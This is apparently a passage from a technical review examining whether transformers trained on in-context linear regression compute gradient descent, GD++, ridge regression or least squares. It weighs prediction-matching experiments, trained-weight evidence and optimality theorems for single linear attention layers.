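where MSE is the mean squared error. The average of two predictors can't beat the Bayes-optimal one, so the right-hand side is at most $2(a+b)$, which is again 0.04 here. Eaton and colleagues emphasise that close agreement doesn't require high accuracy. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, as in the main experiment of Garg and colleagues, and a prompt has ten noiseless examples. These determine $w$ in ten directions and give no information about the other ten, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor has a mean squared error of 10. Two predictors with errors of 10.01 would both look poor, yet their predictions would typically be within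 0.2 of each other, on labels whose typical size is about 4.5.

Similar errors don't in general imply similar outputs, but they do if one of the two predictors is optimal. In that case $b = 0$, and the mean squared difference between their outputs is exactly $a$. Suitably tuned ridge regression is optimal on Gaussian tasks, so if a transformer's error there is within 0.01 of ridge regression's, its predictions must also be within 0.01 of ridge regression's in mean square. Reporting the second result adds no information to the first.

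All of this concerns averages over the training distribution. If the predictions differed by 20 on one prompt in ten thousand and agreed on the rest, that would account for the entire 0.04. The bound therefore barely limits how far apart the predictions can be on rare prompts, and does not limit it at all on prompts that never occur in training.

### Comparing the procedures one direction at a time

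The bound ignores how each procedure works, but for regression we can work out exactly where the procedures differ. For any prompt, the matrix $X^\top X/N$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and the components of the example inputs along them are uncorrelated. Let $s$ be the mean square of the inputs along one of these directions, which is their variance because the inputs are centred on zero. On noiseless data, each procedure handles the directions separately and recovers some fraction of the true weight along each.

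One gradient step from zero recovers a fraction $\eta s$. Each further step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \eta s$, so $t$ steps recover $1-(1-\eta s)^t$. Ridge regression recovers $s/(s+\lambda)$. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per example, so the $\lambda$ in the earlier ridge formula equals $N\lambda$ in this notation. Least squares recovers everything unless $s$ is zero.

The step sizes and the penalty in this table make the first three procedures agree at $s = 1$:

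| Procedure | $s = 0.25$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.75$ | 0.19 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Two gradient steps, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1/3$ | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the variance is 1 in every direction, the first three procedures give identical predictions for every query, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. With uneven variances, their predictions diverge quickly, and a single step gives more than twice the true weight at $s = 3$. Retuning the step sizes can't make them agree over a wide range of $s$, because the fractions have different shapes as functions of $s$. The fraction for one step is a straight line, and the fraction for ridge regression is a curve that flattens out below 1. For two steps it is a parabola that peaks at $s = 2$ and then falls, which is why the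 second row has 0.75 twice.

The queries also affect how visible these gaps are. If the true weight has variance 1 and the queries have variance $s$ along a direction, a gap of $g$ between the fractions of the weight that two procedures recover adds $s g^2$ to the mean squared difference between their predictions. At $s = 0.01$, ridge regression recovers 3% of the weight and least squares recovers all of it, but this gap of 0.97 adds only 0.009. Queries that resemble the examples rarely point along a low-variance direction, so a tester has to choose such a query deliberately to see the disagreement.

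### Short prompts are uneven by chance

Experimenters often draw inputs with equal variance in every direction, the choice that most hides the differences between procedures. Some differences remain because $s$ describes the examples in one prompt, not the distribution they came from. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, use a theorem of Marchenko and Pastur on the spread of such variances. For inputs with unit variance and large $d$ and $N$, they range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/N})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/N})^2$. With 20 dimensions, the range is 0.09 to 2.9 for 40 examples and 0.81 to 1.21 for 2,000.

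Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, give a formula for the best single gradient step, from which we can calculate how much this matters. In the noiseless case with unit variances, the best step size is $N/(N+d+1)$ and leaves a mean squared error of

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{N+d+1}$$

With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, the best single gradient step has an error of 6.9 and least squares has an error of zero, so even a crude comparison would tell them apart. With 2,000 examples, the single step's error falls to 0.21. Noise also narrows the gap. If we add noise with variance 20 to the labels in the 40-example case, the best single step has an error of about 30, compared with about 28 for ridge regression, which is now optimal.

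Wu and colleagues prove a similar but more general result. They let the step size be a matrix and assume that the noise is at least comparable to the signal. If test prompts are about as long as training prompts, the best single step has the same error as optimally tuned ridge regression up to a constant factor, after subtracting the noise that no predictor can avoid. They say the two predictors aren't the same and call the single step a "statistical shortcut". Their errors can still differ measurably within that constant factor, and the single step can do distinctly worse if the prompt lengths don't match.

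### Stopping early resembles ridge regression

Gradient descent stopped before it converges has learned least along the low-variance directions, which are also the ones ridge regression shrinks most. Ali and colleagues studied this resemblance in the limit of very small steps, where only the product $T$ of the step size and the number of steps matters. Along a direction with variance $s$, gradient descent recovers a fraction $1 - e^{-Ts}$ of the least-squares solution. They compare this with ridge regression at $\lambda = 1/T$, which recovers $Ts/(1+Ts)$. Both fractions are close to $Ts$ when $Ts$ is small and close to 1 when it is large, and they never differ by more than about 0.20.

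No choice of $\lambda$ makes the two curves coincide, but the resulting errors are close. With $\lambda = 1/T$, gradient descent's error in estimating $w$ is at most 1.69 times ridge regression's, for any inputs. If we tune each method for the lowest average error over tasks, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, it was 1.0036. Tuned ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for Gaussian tasks, so the identity for excess error applies. It implies that the two methods' predictions in that simulation would differ in mean square by less than 0.5% of ridge regression's error, excluding noise in the query's label.

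Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression are related exactly as well as approximately. Ali and colleagues show that, for small enough step sizes, stopping gradient descent after any number of steps gives the solution of a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each direction. Two steps with $\eta = 0.5$ are equivalent to a penalty of 1/3 where $s = 1$ and 0.82 where $s = 0.25$. So a good fit to ridge regression with one uniform penalty is some evidence against early-stopped gradient descent only if it is accurate enough to rule out penalties that vary in this way.

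Prompt length offers another way to tell them apart. The optimal penalty per example is $\sigma^2/(N\tau^2)$, which falls as the prompt grows, so the matching $T$ has to rise in proportion to $N$. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed step sizes can't raise $T$ this way if it averages over the examples, so it could resemble ridge regression closely at one prompt length and less closely at others. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues has an effective step size that does grow with $N$, as ridge regression would require, but this works only until the steps overshoot.

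### Several ways to compute the ridge prediction

Even a perfect match with ridge regression, on every possible prompt, would leave the computation open. The ridge weights have two algebraic forms:

$$(X^\top X + \lambda I_d)^{-1}X^\top y = X^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I_N)^{-1} y$$

Here $\lambda$ is again the total penalty. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) proves the identity in one line by multiplying out both sides. The left side inverts a $d \times d$ matrix that describes how the input coordinates vary together. The right side inverts an $N \times N$ matrix that holds the dot products between examples.

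The earlier one-dimensional example with $\lambda = 1$ used the left-hand form to get a weight of 2.5 and a prediction of 10. The right-hand form gives the same prediction without computing that weight. It multiplies the examples' coefficients, 0.5 and 1, by their dot products with the query, 4 and 8, and adds the results to get $2 + 8 = 10$. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes the right-hand form as the simplest case of the "kernel trick", a way of fitting functions that uses the inputs only through their dot products.

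The right-hand form looks more like attention because it ends in a sum over examples, weighted by their similarity to the query. But the two forms give the same output for every prompt, so no test of outputs could distinguish them. Gradient descent also has two such forms, one that updates a weight vector and one that updates the labels.

A network could also reach the ridge prediction by gradient descent. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that runs gradient descent on the penalised loss to approximate the ridge solution to any desired accuracy. The number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy and with the ratio of the largest $s + \lambda$ to the smallest. For variances between 0.25 and 3 and a per-example penalty of 1/3, each further decimal place takes about 26 layers. Most transformers in this debate have fewer layers than that, so for uneven prompts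 their depth limits how much this can explain. For nearly even prompts the ratio is close to 1, and a few layers may be enough.

### Properties that separate the candidates

**Linearity in the labels.** If the inputs stay fixed, the predictions of gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares are all weighted sums of the labels, so doubling every label doubles the prediction. Testing a network for this can rule out all three procedures but can't distinguish between them. Bayes-optimal predictors for other task distributions can fail the test. Suppose the hidden weight is either 1 or 3, equally often, and the noise has variance 1. After one example with input 1 and label 2.5, the best estimate of the weight is 2.46. If the label is 5 instead, the best estimate is 2.995 rather than 4.92. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) has a similar case, in which the hidden weights use either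 all of the dimensions or only half of them. The optimal predictor blends two least-squares fits in proportions that depend on the labels.

Least squares, ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent all use sums over the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't affect their predictions. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights after each example, so its predictions do depend on the order. Take the earlier two-dimensional prompt, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, labels 2 and 1, and a query of $(0,1)$. If each update adds half the current error times the input, one pass in this order predicts 0, and one pass in the reverse order predicts 0.5. Shen and colleagues use sensitivity to order to compare in-context learning in language models with gradient descent. Many transformers complicate this test because each token receives information only from earlier tokens. In these transformers,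 the label-updating construction would revise each label using only the examples before it, so its predictions would also depend on the order from the second layer on.

Plain gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares give the same predictions when all the inputs and the query are rotated together, because they depend on the inputs only through dot products. Preconditioned gradient descent generally doesn't, because its fixed matrix treats some directions differently from others. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) shows that if the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and the weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, the single layer of linear attention that minimises the training loss takes one gradient step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$. A change in a transformer's predictions under rotation would therefore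 be evidence against plain gradient descent, but not against every version of gradient descent.

Doubling the inputs and the query while keeping the labels fixed halves the hidden weight, so the correct prediction stays the same. In the one-dimensional example, least squares still predicts 12. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ moves from 10 to 11.4, because the same penalty now has less effect. With $\eta = 0.32$, the prediction after one gradient step goes from 9.6 to 38.4, and after two steps it goes from 11.52 to $-46$. Doubling the inputs is one of the simplest ways to tell these procedures apart, and unlike comparing variances, it works even in one dimension.

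A single plain gradient step uses the same step size in every direction, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) notes that it can't reach a small prediction error when the input variances are uneven. With variances of 0.25 and 3, the best single step leaves a mean squared error of 0.21 however long the prompt is, almost all of it from the direction with the smaller variance. Least squares doesn't have this lower limit on its error. A single preconditioned step doesn't either, because its best matrix for very long prompts is the inverse of the input covariance, which makes it a step of Newton's method.

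But training fixes the preconditioner, whereas least squares computes the variances from each prompt. If we swap the two variances after training, least squares still recovers the full weight in both directions, but the preconditioned step estimates 12 times the true weight in one direction and a twelfth of it in the other.

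## Evidence from matching predictions

A well-trained network will agree closely with any good predictor on prompts like those it was trained on. The value of the early experiments therefore depends on which predictors the researchers compared with the network and how freely they could adjust those predictors.

### Errors close to least squares

Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by the number of dimensions, so always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. In 20 dimensions, averaged over 1,280 prompts, their 12-layer network had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares has an error of exactly zero in both cases. Nearest-neighbour averaging did far worse than the network.

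Garg and colleagues also ruled out memorisation. The network saw 32 million weight vectors during training, but using the best of these for each test prompt would still give an error of about 0.2, higher than the network's. Another network, trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, had a similar error to the first, although using the best of its training vectors would give an error of about 0.5. They concluded that the network encodes some algorithm for linear regression, but did not say which.

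Their results do rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer with fixed step sizes. Under the Marchenko–Pastur approximation from earlier, 12 steps with one well-chosen step size leave an error of roughly 0.17 after 20 examples and 0.01 after 40. Even with a separate ideal step size for each step, the error after 20 examples can't fall below about 0.08, well above the network's 0.02. Low error doesn't distinguish between the algorithms that are fast enough to reach it.

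### The closest predictor on a list

Akyürek and colleagues compared the network's predictions with those of a textbook method in two ways. They measured the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions. They also fitted a linear rule to the network's predictions on extra queries and compared its weights with the textbook method's weights.

Their main network had 16 layers and trained on noiseless problems in eight dimensions. Least squares matched its predictions most closely, with a squared difference per dimension below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Gradient descent matched much less well, but they ran it for only one step or one pass through the examples, with learning rates between 0.01 and 0.03. Even with the best learning rate, a single step on eight examples leaves an error of 0.53 per dimension, while least squares leaves none. Gradient descent run for many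 steps would have approached least squares and matched the network about as well, so this comparison can't distinguish the two.

They then added noise to the labels and varied its variance $\sigma^2$ relative to the variance $\tau^2$ of the hidden weights. This table gives some of the mean squared differences per dimension, in hundred-thousandths, for prompts with fewer examples than dimensions:

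| Compared with | No noise | $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 1/4$ | $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 4/9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.3 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 1/4$ | 169 | 3.3 | 68 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 4/9$ | 483 | 75 | 6.1 |

Akyürek and colleagues found that, at every noise level they tried, the transformer's predictions most closely matched those of the ridge predictor that is Bayes-optimal for that level. The match is impressively precise, but training on squared error favors exactly this result, so it mostly confirms that training worked. They place these results at Marr's computational level, and they looked for evidence about the algorithm in the network's internal states.

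Akyürek and colleagues' experiment on depth is more informative, because shallow networks are far from optimal and their predictions need not match those of any particular method. On noiseless problems, one-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though they were "not well-approximated in an absolute sense". Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers describe these changes with depth as algorithmic phase transitions.

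I'm not sure the word "transitions" is warranted, since the list of candidates didn't include gradient descent with several steps.

Early-stopped gradient descent resembles ridge regression, so a three-layer network that ran three gradient steps might well have matched ridge regression most closely. A single iterative method that ran more steps in deeper networks would also produce roughly the whole sequence, from one gradient step through ridge regression to least squares.

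### Comparing implicit weight vectors

Von Oswald and colleagues compared a single trained layer of linear self-attention with one gradient step from zero. They tuned the step's learning rate on 10,000 tasks, then averaged three measures over 10,000 validation tasks: the difference between the two models' predictions, the cosine similarity between their sensitivities, and the distance between those sensitivities. A model's sensitivity is the derivative of its prediction with respect to the query, or how much the prediction changes when the query changes slightly.

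For a fixed context, this network's prediction is linear in the query and can be written as $\hat{w} \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Its gradient with respect to the query is $\hat{w}$, the implicit weight vector. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the prediction after one gradient step rises by 2.4 for each unit added to the query, which matches the weight that gradient descent would produce.

The measures can give different results. In the earlier two-dimensional example, two gradient steps gave the weights $(1.25, 0)$ and ridge regression gave $(1, 0)$, and both made the same prediction. The weight vectors point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. Only the distance between them, 0.25, shows that they are different predictors.

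The three measures overlap, however. If the entries of the query are independent with mean zero and equal variance, the mean squared difference in predictions is the squared distance between the weight vectors times that variance, which is 1/3 in this experiment. Sensitivities are convenient because one query gives the whole vector, but they are not independent evidence. An average cosine is also ambiguous, since 0.99 could mean that every pair of vectors is eight degrees apart, or that one pair in a hundred is at right angles and the rest point in the same direction.

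For a single layer, the agreement was almost perfect on all three measures. If the distance is zero for a context, the two models give the same prediction for every possible query in that context. This determines the function, at least on the contexts tested, but any computation that arrives at the same vector would match equally well, whether it stores weights, revises labels or adds up weighted labels. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that "the underlying algorithms could still be different", and then examined the trained weights and the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

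The existence of an implicit weight vector isn't evidence for gradient descent either. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov et al., 2024) proves that every layer of such a linear transformer maintains one, whatever its parameters are. Even a network with random parameters has one, though its predictions will be poor.

In a standard transformer with softmax, the prediction need not be linear in the query, so its sensitivity to the query is only a local slope. Garg and colleagues had already measured this slope in their 12-layer network. With at least 20 examples, it pointed almost exactly along the true $w$, and with fewer it pointed along the part of $w$ that the examples determine. Least squares would produce the same result, as would any other accurate method.

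### GD++ and its adjustable parameters

Deeper networks no longer matched plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network that applies the same layer twice, and a five-layer network with different parameters in each layer. Both beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, even when its learning rates were tuned, but closely matched a variant the researchers named GD++.

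GD++ takes a gradient step in each layer and also changes every input, including the query:

$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This multiplies the inputs by $1 - \gamma\mu$ along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, so the eigenvalue becomes $\mu(1-\gamma\mu)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so a single step size suits both directions better and later steps make faster progress.

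After five plain gradient steps, the fraction of error remaining along a direction is a polynomial of degree 5 in $\mu$. In GD++, each transformation triples the degree of the eigenvalue, so five layers give a polynomial of degree $1+3+9+27+81 = 121$. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, with suitable parameters, GD++ is a second-order method like Newton's. After an initial phase, the number of correct digits roughly doubles every few steps, whereas plain gradient descent gains digits at a constant rate, so the name "gradient descent" fits GD++ only loosely. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that standard transformers also resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent.

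To match the five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues needed a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten parameters in total. Blaine, who runs an AI safety group in Tokyo, objected in a forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, that switching to GD++ "gives the authors a bunch of free variables they can adjust" until the results fit. Blaine had never come across GD++ before and suspected that the researchers had searched for an algorithm that matched. Blaine also asked why a one-layer network would match plain gradient descent if GD++ is better.

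In the construction for GD++, each layer updates the labels using the old inputs, so the transformed inputs matter only to the next layer. A one-layer network has no next layer, so $\gamma$ can't affect its prediction. For the same reason, the fifth layer's $\gamma$ has no effect in the five-layer comparison, and only nine of the ten parameters affect the prediction.

Revising a hypothesis after it fails is ordinary science. Blaine largely accepts this, and praises von Oswald and colleagues for publishing the poor matches and looking for a better explanation. A reader commented under the post that GD++ is close to what one would expect from gradient descent on linear regression. The comment has some merit, since the factor $1-\gamma\mu$ has the same form as the factor by which a plain gradient step shrinks the error. Von Oswald and colleagues also made a prediction that could have failed.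 They calculated which $\gamma$ would best even out the eigenvalues on their tasks, and the values in trained two-layer networks were close to it, though slightly smaller.

They trained the learning rates and $\gamma$ to reduce prediction error on the tasks, as they had trained the transformer, and not to imitate the transformer's outputs. This weakens Blaine's complaint, because the training could not fit the parameters to the network's quirks. But it also makes the match less surprising, since two flexible models trained on the same loss tend towards the same predictions.

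GD++ is a restricted version of the network it is supposed to explain. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that if a layer's matrices are diagonal and treat all input coordinates alike, four numbers describe how inputs and labels affect each other. GD++ keeps two of these and sets the other two to zero. The comparison therefore shows that a simplified linear transformer can do about as well as the full one on this task and make nearly the same predictions. This is notable because the full five-layer network has about 1,200 effective parameters. Checking whether the trained network has this simplified form requires examining its weights.

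Vladymyrov and colleagues also found that the match fails when the amount of noise varies from prompt to prompt. GD++ did poorly on this task, much like ridge regression with one fixed penalty. Trained linear transformers did much better by using the two numbers that GD++ leaves out, one of which lets a layer shrink its predictions when the labels are noisy. The success of GD++ on noiseless tasks is therefore partly due to the choice of task.

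Agreement was also weaker in more standard architectures. A single softmax attention head couldn't reach the loss of one gradient step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap and greatly improved the alignment, but not to the level of linear attention. Blaine takes any cosine similarity below 1 to mean that the models are different. Such a value does rule out exact equality, but a network could still run an approximate version of the algorithm.

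### Controls for an adjustable comparison

A fairer test would allow rival algorithms as many adjustable parameters as GD++. Gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, would also have ten parameters if each of five steps had its own step size and momentum. But its remaining error is still a polynomial of degree 5, so it would probably match the network less closely than GD++ does. Newton's method for inverting a matrix is a stronger candidate. It squares the remaining error at each step, which gives $(1-\alpha\mu)^{32}$ after five steps with only one adjustable number, $\alpha$. If a version with a few more parameters matched the network as well as GD++ does, the predictions would give no reason to prefer either.

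It would also help to measure how closely two transformers match each other when they are trained from different random weights. A comparator that matches a transformer equally closely has probably captured every feature of the predictions that training reliably produces. Researchers should then freeze the comparator's parameters and test it on new distributions, preferably ones where the candidate algorithms make different predictions, such as inputs with uneven variances. Von Oswald and colleagues ran tests on new distributions, but the comparison would be more informative if it included equally tuned alternatives alongside GD++.

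Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to this design in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on curved functions. The best predictor for these functions is kernel ridge regression, which replaces the dot products in ridge regression with another measure of similarity. They then compared estimates read from each layer with the successive steps of five classical algorithms for computing that predictor.

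The controls suggest that the agreement is genuine. Untrained networks showed almost no similarity to the correct solution at any depth, and trained networks matched the similarity measure used to generate the data more closely than they matched other measures. But the late layers were about equally similar to all five algorithms, because all five converge to the same answer.

### Comparing models one context at a time

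*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended these comparisons to classification. In the main experiment, each context has 100 labelled points on a sphere in five dimensions, 20 from each of five classes. Each class has a hidden central direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction is nearest. The network has one attention layer and outputs a probability for each class.

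They compared linear attention with one gradient step from zero. This step scores each class by summing the dot products between the query and that class's examples, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. They compared softmax attention with a kernel version of the step, which gives examples near the query much more weight than distant ones and divides by the total weight. They chose its two constants, which set how quickly the weight falls with distance and the overall size of the scores, to give the lowest loss on 10,000 contexts.

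One set of comparisons used the three measures from von Oswald and colleagues, averaged over 100 contexts. The other used scatter plots of the loss, the probability of the correct class and the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. Each plot showed 512 contexts as points, with the network's value on one axis and the comparator's on the other. For both kinds of attention, the average differences were small and the points lay close to the diagonal.

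The plots can reveal exceptions that an average hides. If the two models had the same average loss but had high loss on different contexts, the points would scatter away from the diagonal. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, so the plots of loss and correct-class probability contain the same information. All three plots can miss a disagreement about the wrong classes. Suppose both models give the correct class a probability of 0.6, but one gives the two wrong classes 0.3 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The models then have identical loss, correct-class probability and entropy, despite their different predictions. The averaged difference in predictions would detect this, and the sensitivities would also show whether the models respond alike to small changes in the query.

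The match was less complete in other dimensions. In two dimensions, the sensitivities of the softmax network were too unstable to compute. In ten, the network and its comparator differed slightly, which Dragutinović and colleagues attribute to unfinished training. To check that their measures could detect a poor match, they changed the comparator's two constants in three dimensions from 7.15 and 31.07, the values they had read from a trained network, to 5 and 25. This produced large differences.

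They also tested a rival with the same number of adjustable constants, kernel gradient descent with a fixed step size. It was nearly as accurate as the softmax network, so mainly the loss distinguished the two. The rival's loss was higher because one step size can't suit both crowded and sparse regions of the sphere.

The better-matching comparator is an odd kind of gradient descent, though. Ordinary gradient descent learns one model from the examples and can then use it to answer any number of queries. This comparator's step size depends on how many examples lie near the query, so it has no single updated model to use for every query. It is at least as natural to describe its formula as a similarity-weighted vote among the examples.

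In some training runs, the network instead attended to the examples farthest from the query and used their labels as evidence against those classes. This strategy was less common than favouring nearby examples, and appeared more often when there were few classes. The computation a network learns can therefore depend on the random seed, even for one layer and one task.

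## Evidence from trained weights

The strongest evidence that training produces gradient descent comes from networks with a single layer of linear self-attention. In these networks, we can compare the trained weights directly with hand-built weights that carry out one gradient step.

### Averaging trained and hand-built weights

Two matrix products determine what the layer does. $W_{KQ} = W_K^\top W_Q$ sets the attention scores, and $W_{PV} = P W_V$ sets what the layer adds to each token. Both are 11 by 11 when there are ten input coordinates and one label. In the hand-built layer, $W_{KQ}$ is the identity matrix with the label's diagonal entry set to zero. $W_{PV}$ has a single non-zero entry, $-\eta/N$, which acts on the labels.

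Multiplying $W_{KQ}$ by any nonzero constant and dividing $W_{PV}$ by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues removed this ambiguity by dividing the trained $W_{KQ}$ by the average of its diagonal and multiplying $W_{PV}$ by the same number. The trained matrices then looked just like the hand-built ones. They also averaged the two sets of matrices entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same loss as the trained layer and gradient descent.

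Averaging two networks' weights can be a demanding test, because the networks may compute the same function with weights whose average computes a different one. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one number and then by another. The pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by about 1.56. If we first rescale each pair so that its first number is 1 and its product stays the same, both become (1, 1), and their average also returns the input unchanged.

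### Applying the layer repeatedly

Von Oswald and colleagues applied the one-layer network repeatedly by feeding its output back into it. They had trained the layer for a single use and tuned the learning rate of gradient descent for a single step, and both methods diverged quickly when repeated. When they multiplied every update by 0.75, the two losses fell together over 50 steps. The two methods also performed about equally with other multipliers, although gradient descent was slightly more robust.

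They diverged because of the step size. These tasks had ten examples in ten dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and the best size for a single step is about 1.5. Repeated steps of that size diverge along any direction in which the examples have a variance above 1.32. By the Marchenko–Pastur approximation, the largest variance in a typical prompt is about 1.33, so many prompts are near or over the limit. Damping by 0.75 raises the limit to 1.76.

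### Theorems about the best single layer

Three papers from 2023 prove that the hand-built solution, or a close variant of it, is the best that one layer of linear self-attention can do on regression prompts.

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* assumes noiseless labels, Gaussian inputs with any covariance, and hidden weights from a standard Gaussian. It proves that a layer with the lowest possible loss takes one gradient step from zero, multiplied by a fixed matrix. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, this matrix multiplies the gradient by

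$$\frac{1}{\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For two directions with variances 0.25 and 3 and ten examples per prompt, the multipliers are 1.67 and 0.28. As prompts get longer, they approach 4 and 0.33, the inverses of the variances. The sum in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples, somewhat like a ridge penalty. If every variance is 1, the formula reduces to the best plain step given earlier, of size $N/(N+d+1)$.

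This describes the lowest loss but does not guarantee that training reaches it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that it does, for the same data, with an unlimited supply of prompts and infinitely small training steps. The proof also requires all weights to start at zero except the entry that passes labels through and the block that compares inputs with inputs. That block starts as a random matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the overall scale must be small enough. A network that starts this way already computes a gradient step, preconditioned by a random matrix, before any training. The theorem shows that training then finds the right matrix, but it doesn't show gradient descent emerging in a network that was computing something else.

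*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* allows noisy labels. It proves that if the inputs and hidden weights come from standard Gaussians, every layer with the lowest loss takes one plain gradient step from zero, with a step size that depends on the noise. The proof does not cover whether training reaches such a layer.

### What else could one layer have learned?

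These theorems are less surprising once we write down everything that one linear layer can compute. The prediction depends on just two pieces of the weights: the bottom row of $W_{PV}$, and the columns of $W_{KQ}$ that multiply the query's input. Call the entries of that row $p$ (a vector) and $c$ (a number), and split those columns into a $d \times d$ matrix $M$ and a last row $b$. If keys and values come only from the examples, the prediction is

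$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p\cdot x_i + c\,y_i)\left(x_i^\top M x_{\text{query}} + y_i\, b\cdot x_{\text{query}}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four kinds of term. One contains no labels and one contains squared labels, so neither changes if we flip the sign of every label. But the right answer does flip. When $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, as in all these experiments, these two terms are as likely to push the prediction the wrong way as the right way, and they only add to the expected squared error. The other two terms combine into

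$$\hat{y} = x_{\text{query}}^\top A \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = cM^\top + b\,p^\top$$

This is the formula for one gradient step from zero, preconditioned by $A$.

Training did not have to choose between gradient descent and least squares, because the layer cannot compute least squares. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* notes that the layer's output is at most quadratic in the example inputs, while ridge regression needs a matrix inverse, which is a far more complicated function of them. Training only had to choose $A$. If the tasks also look the same after any rotation, the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity, which leaves only the step size to learn.

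A theorem in the same paper replaces the linear tasks with nonlinear ones, such as labels produced by a deep neural network with random weights. It requires only that the distribution of tasks stays the same under rotations and sign flips. The best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss. The paper suggests that this is because the architecture prevents the network from using more complex structure in the labels. In an extreme case, each label is the squared length of the input, with one random sign shared by the whole prompt. A single example is enough to learn this task. The theorem still applies, but the best step size is zero, so the layer predicts zero for every query.

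The formula also weakens the evidence from averaging. If a trained layer agrees with a plain gradient step on every training prompt, in two or more dimensions, then the terms without labels and with squared labels must vanish, so $p$ and $b$ must be zero. The remaining weights must match the hand-built ones up to the rescaling that von Oswald and colleagues corrected for. The near-perfect agreement in predictions therefore almost guaranteed that the weights would match. In most networks, inspecting the weights can show which of many possible computations produces the predictions, but in this layer essentially only one computation could produce them.

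Any successful training method would have ended at this $A$, because it has the lowest loss, so finding it shows that training worked well. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that nothing forced training to find it. In ten dimensions $A$ has 100 entries, and most choices would be useless. With $A = -I$, for example, the step goes uphill. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained with a standard optimizer from random weights, without the special starting point that the convergence theorem needs.

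The trained layer works when applied repeatedly, which is a better argument for the defenders because the training loss did not guarantee it. In a single pass the query's label slot is zero, so the loss doesn't depend on how a token's own label affects its attention scores. The loss also doesn't depend on what the layer adds to the inputs. Both matter when we apply the layer again, and large stray weights in those places would have ruined the second step. They evidently did not, probably because the weights started small and training did nothing to enlarge them. The layer can therefore serve as one step of an iterative method, even though it was trained in a network that takes only one step.

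### Hidden weights with a non-zero average

The argument that reduced everything to one formula assumed that $w$ and $-w$ were equally likely. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) dropped this assumption by drawing the hidden weights from a Gaussian centred on some vector $w_*$ instead of zero. A sensible learner would then start from $w_*$ and use the examples to correct it, so the paper compared trained linear layers with one gradient step from $w_*$.

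With ten examples in ten dimensions, the trained layers did worse than this gradient step. Adding attention heads helped until there were 11, and Xie and colleagues prove that using more than $d+1$ heads can't lower the best achievable loss any further. Even with 11 heads, a gap remained, and it grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_*$.

A short calculation shows where a gap like this comes from. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the best plain step from $w_*$ leaves a mean squared error of 5.2, while the best one from zero leaves $0.52\,(10 + \lVert w_*\rVert^2)$, which is 7.3 if $w_*$ has length 2. The trained layer can do somewhat better than a plain step from zero because the term without labels is now useful. Over a long prompt, this term averages out to a fixed linear function of the query, so it can stand in for the missing starting guess $w_* \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. With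 only ten examples, it is a noisy substitute. The trained layer is then taking neither a gradient step from zero nor quite one from $w_*$.

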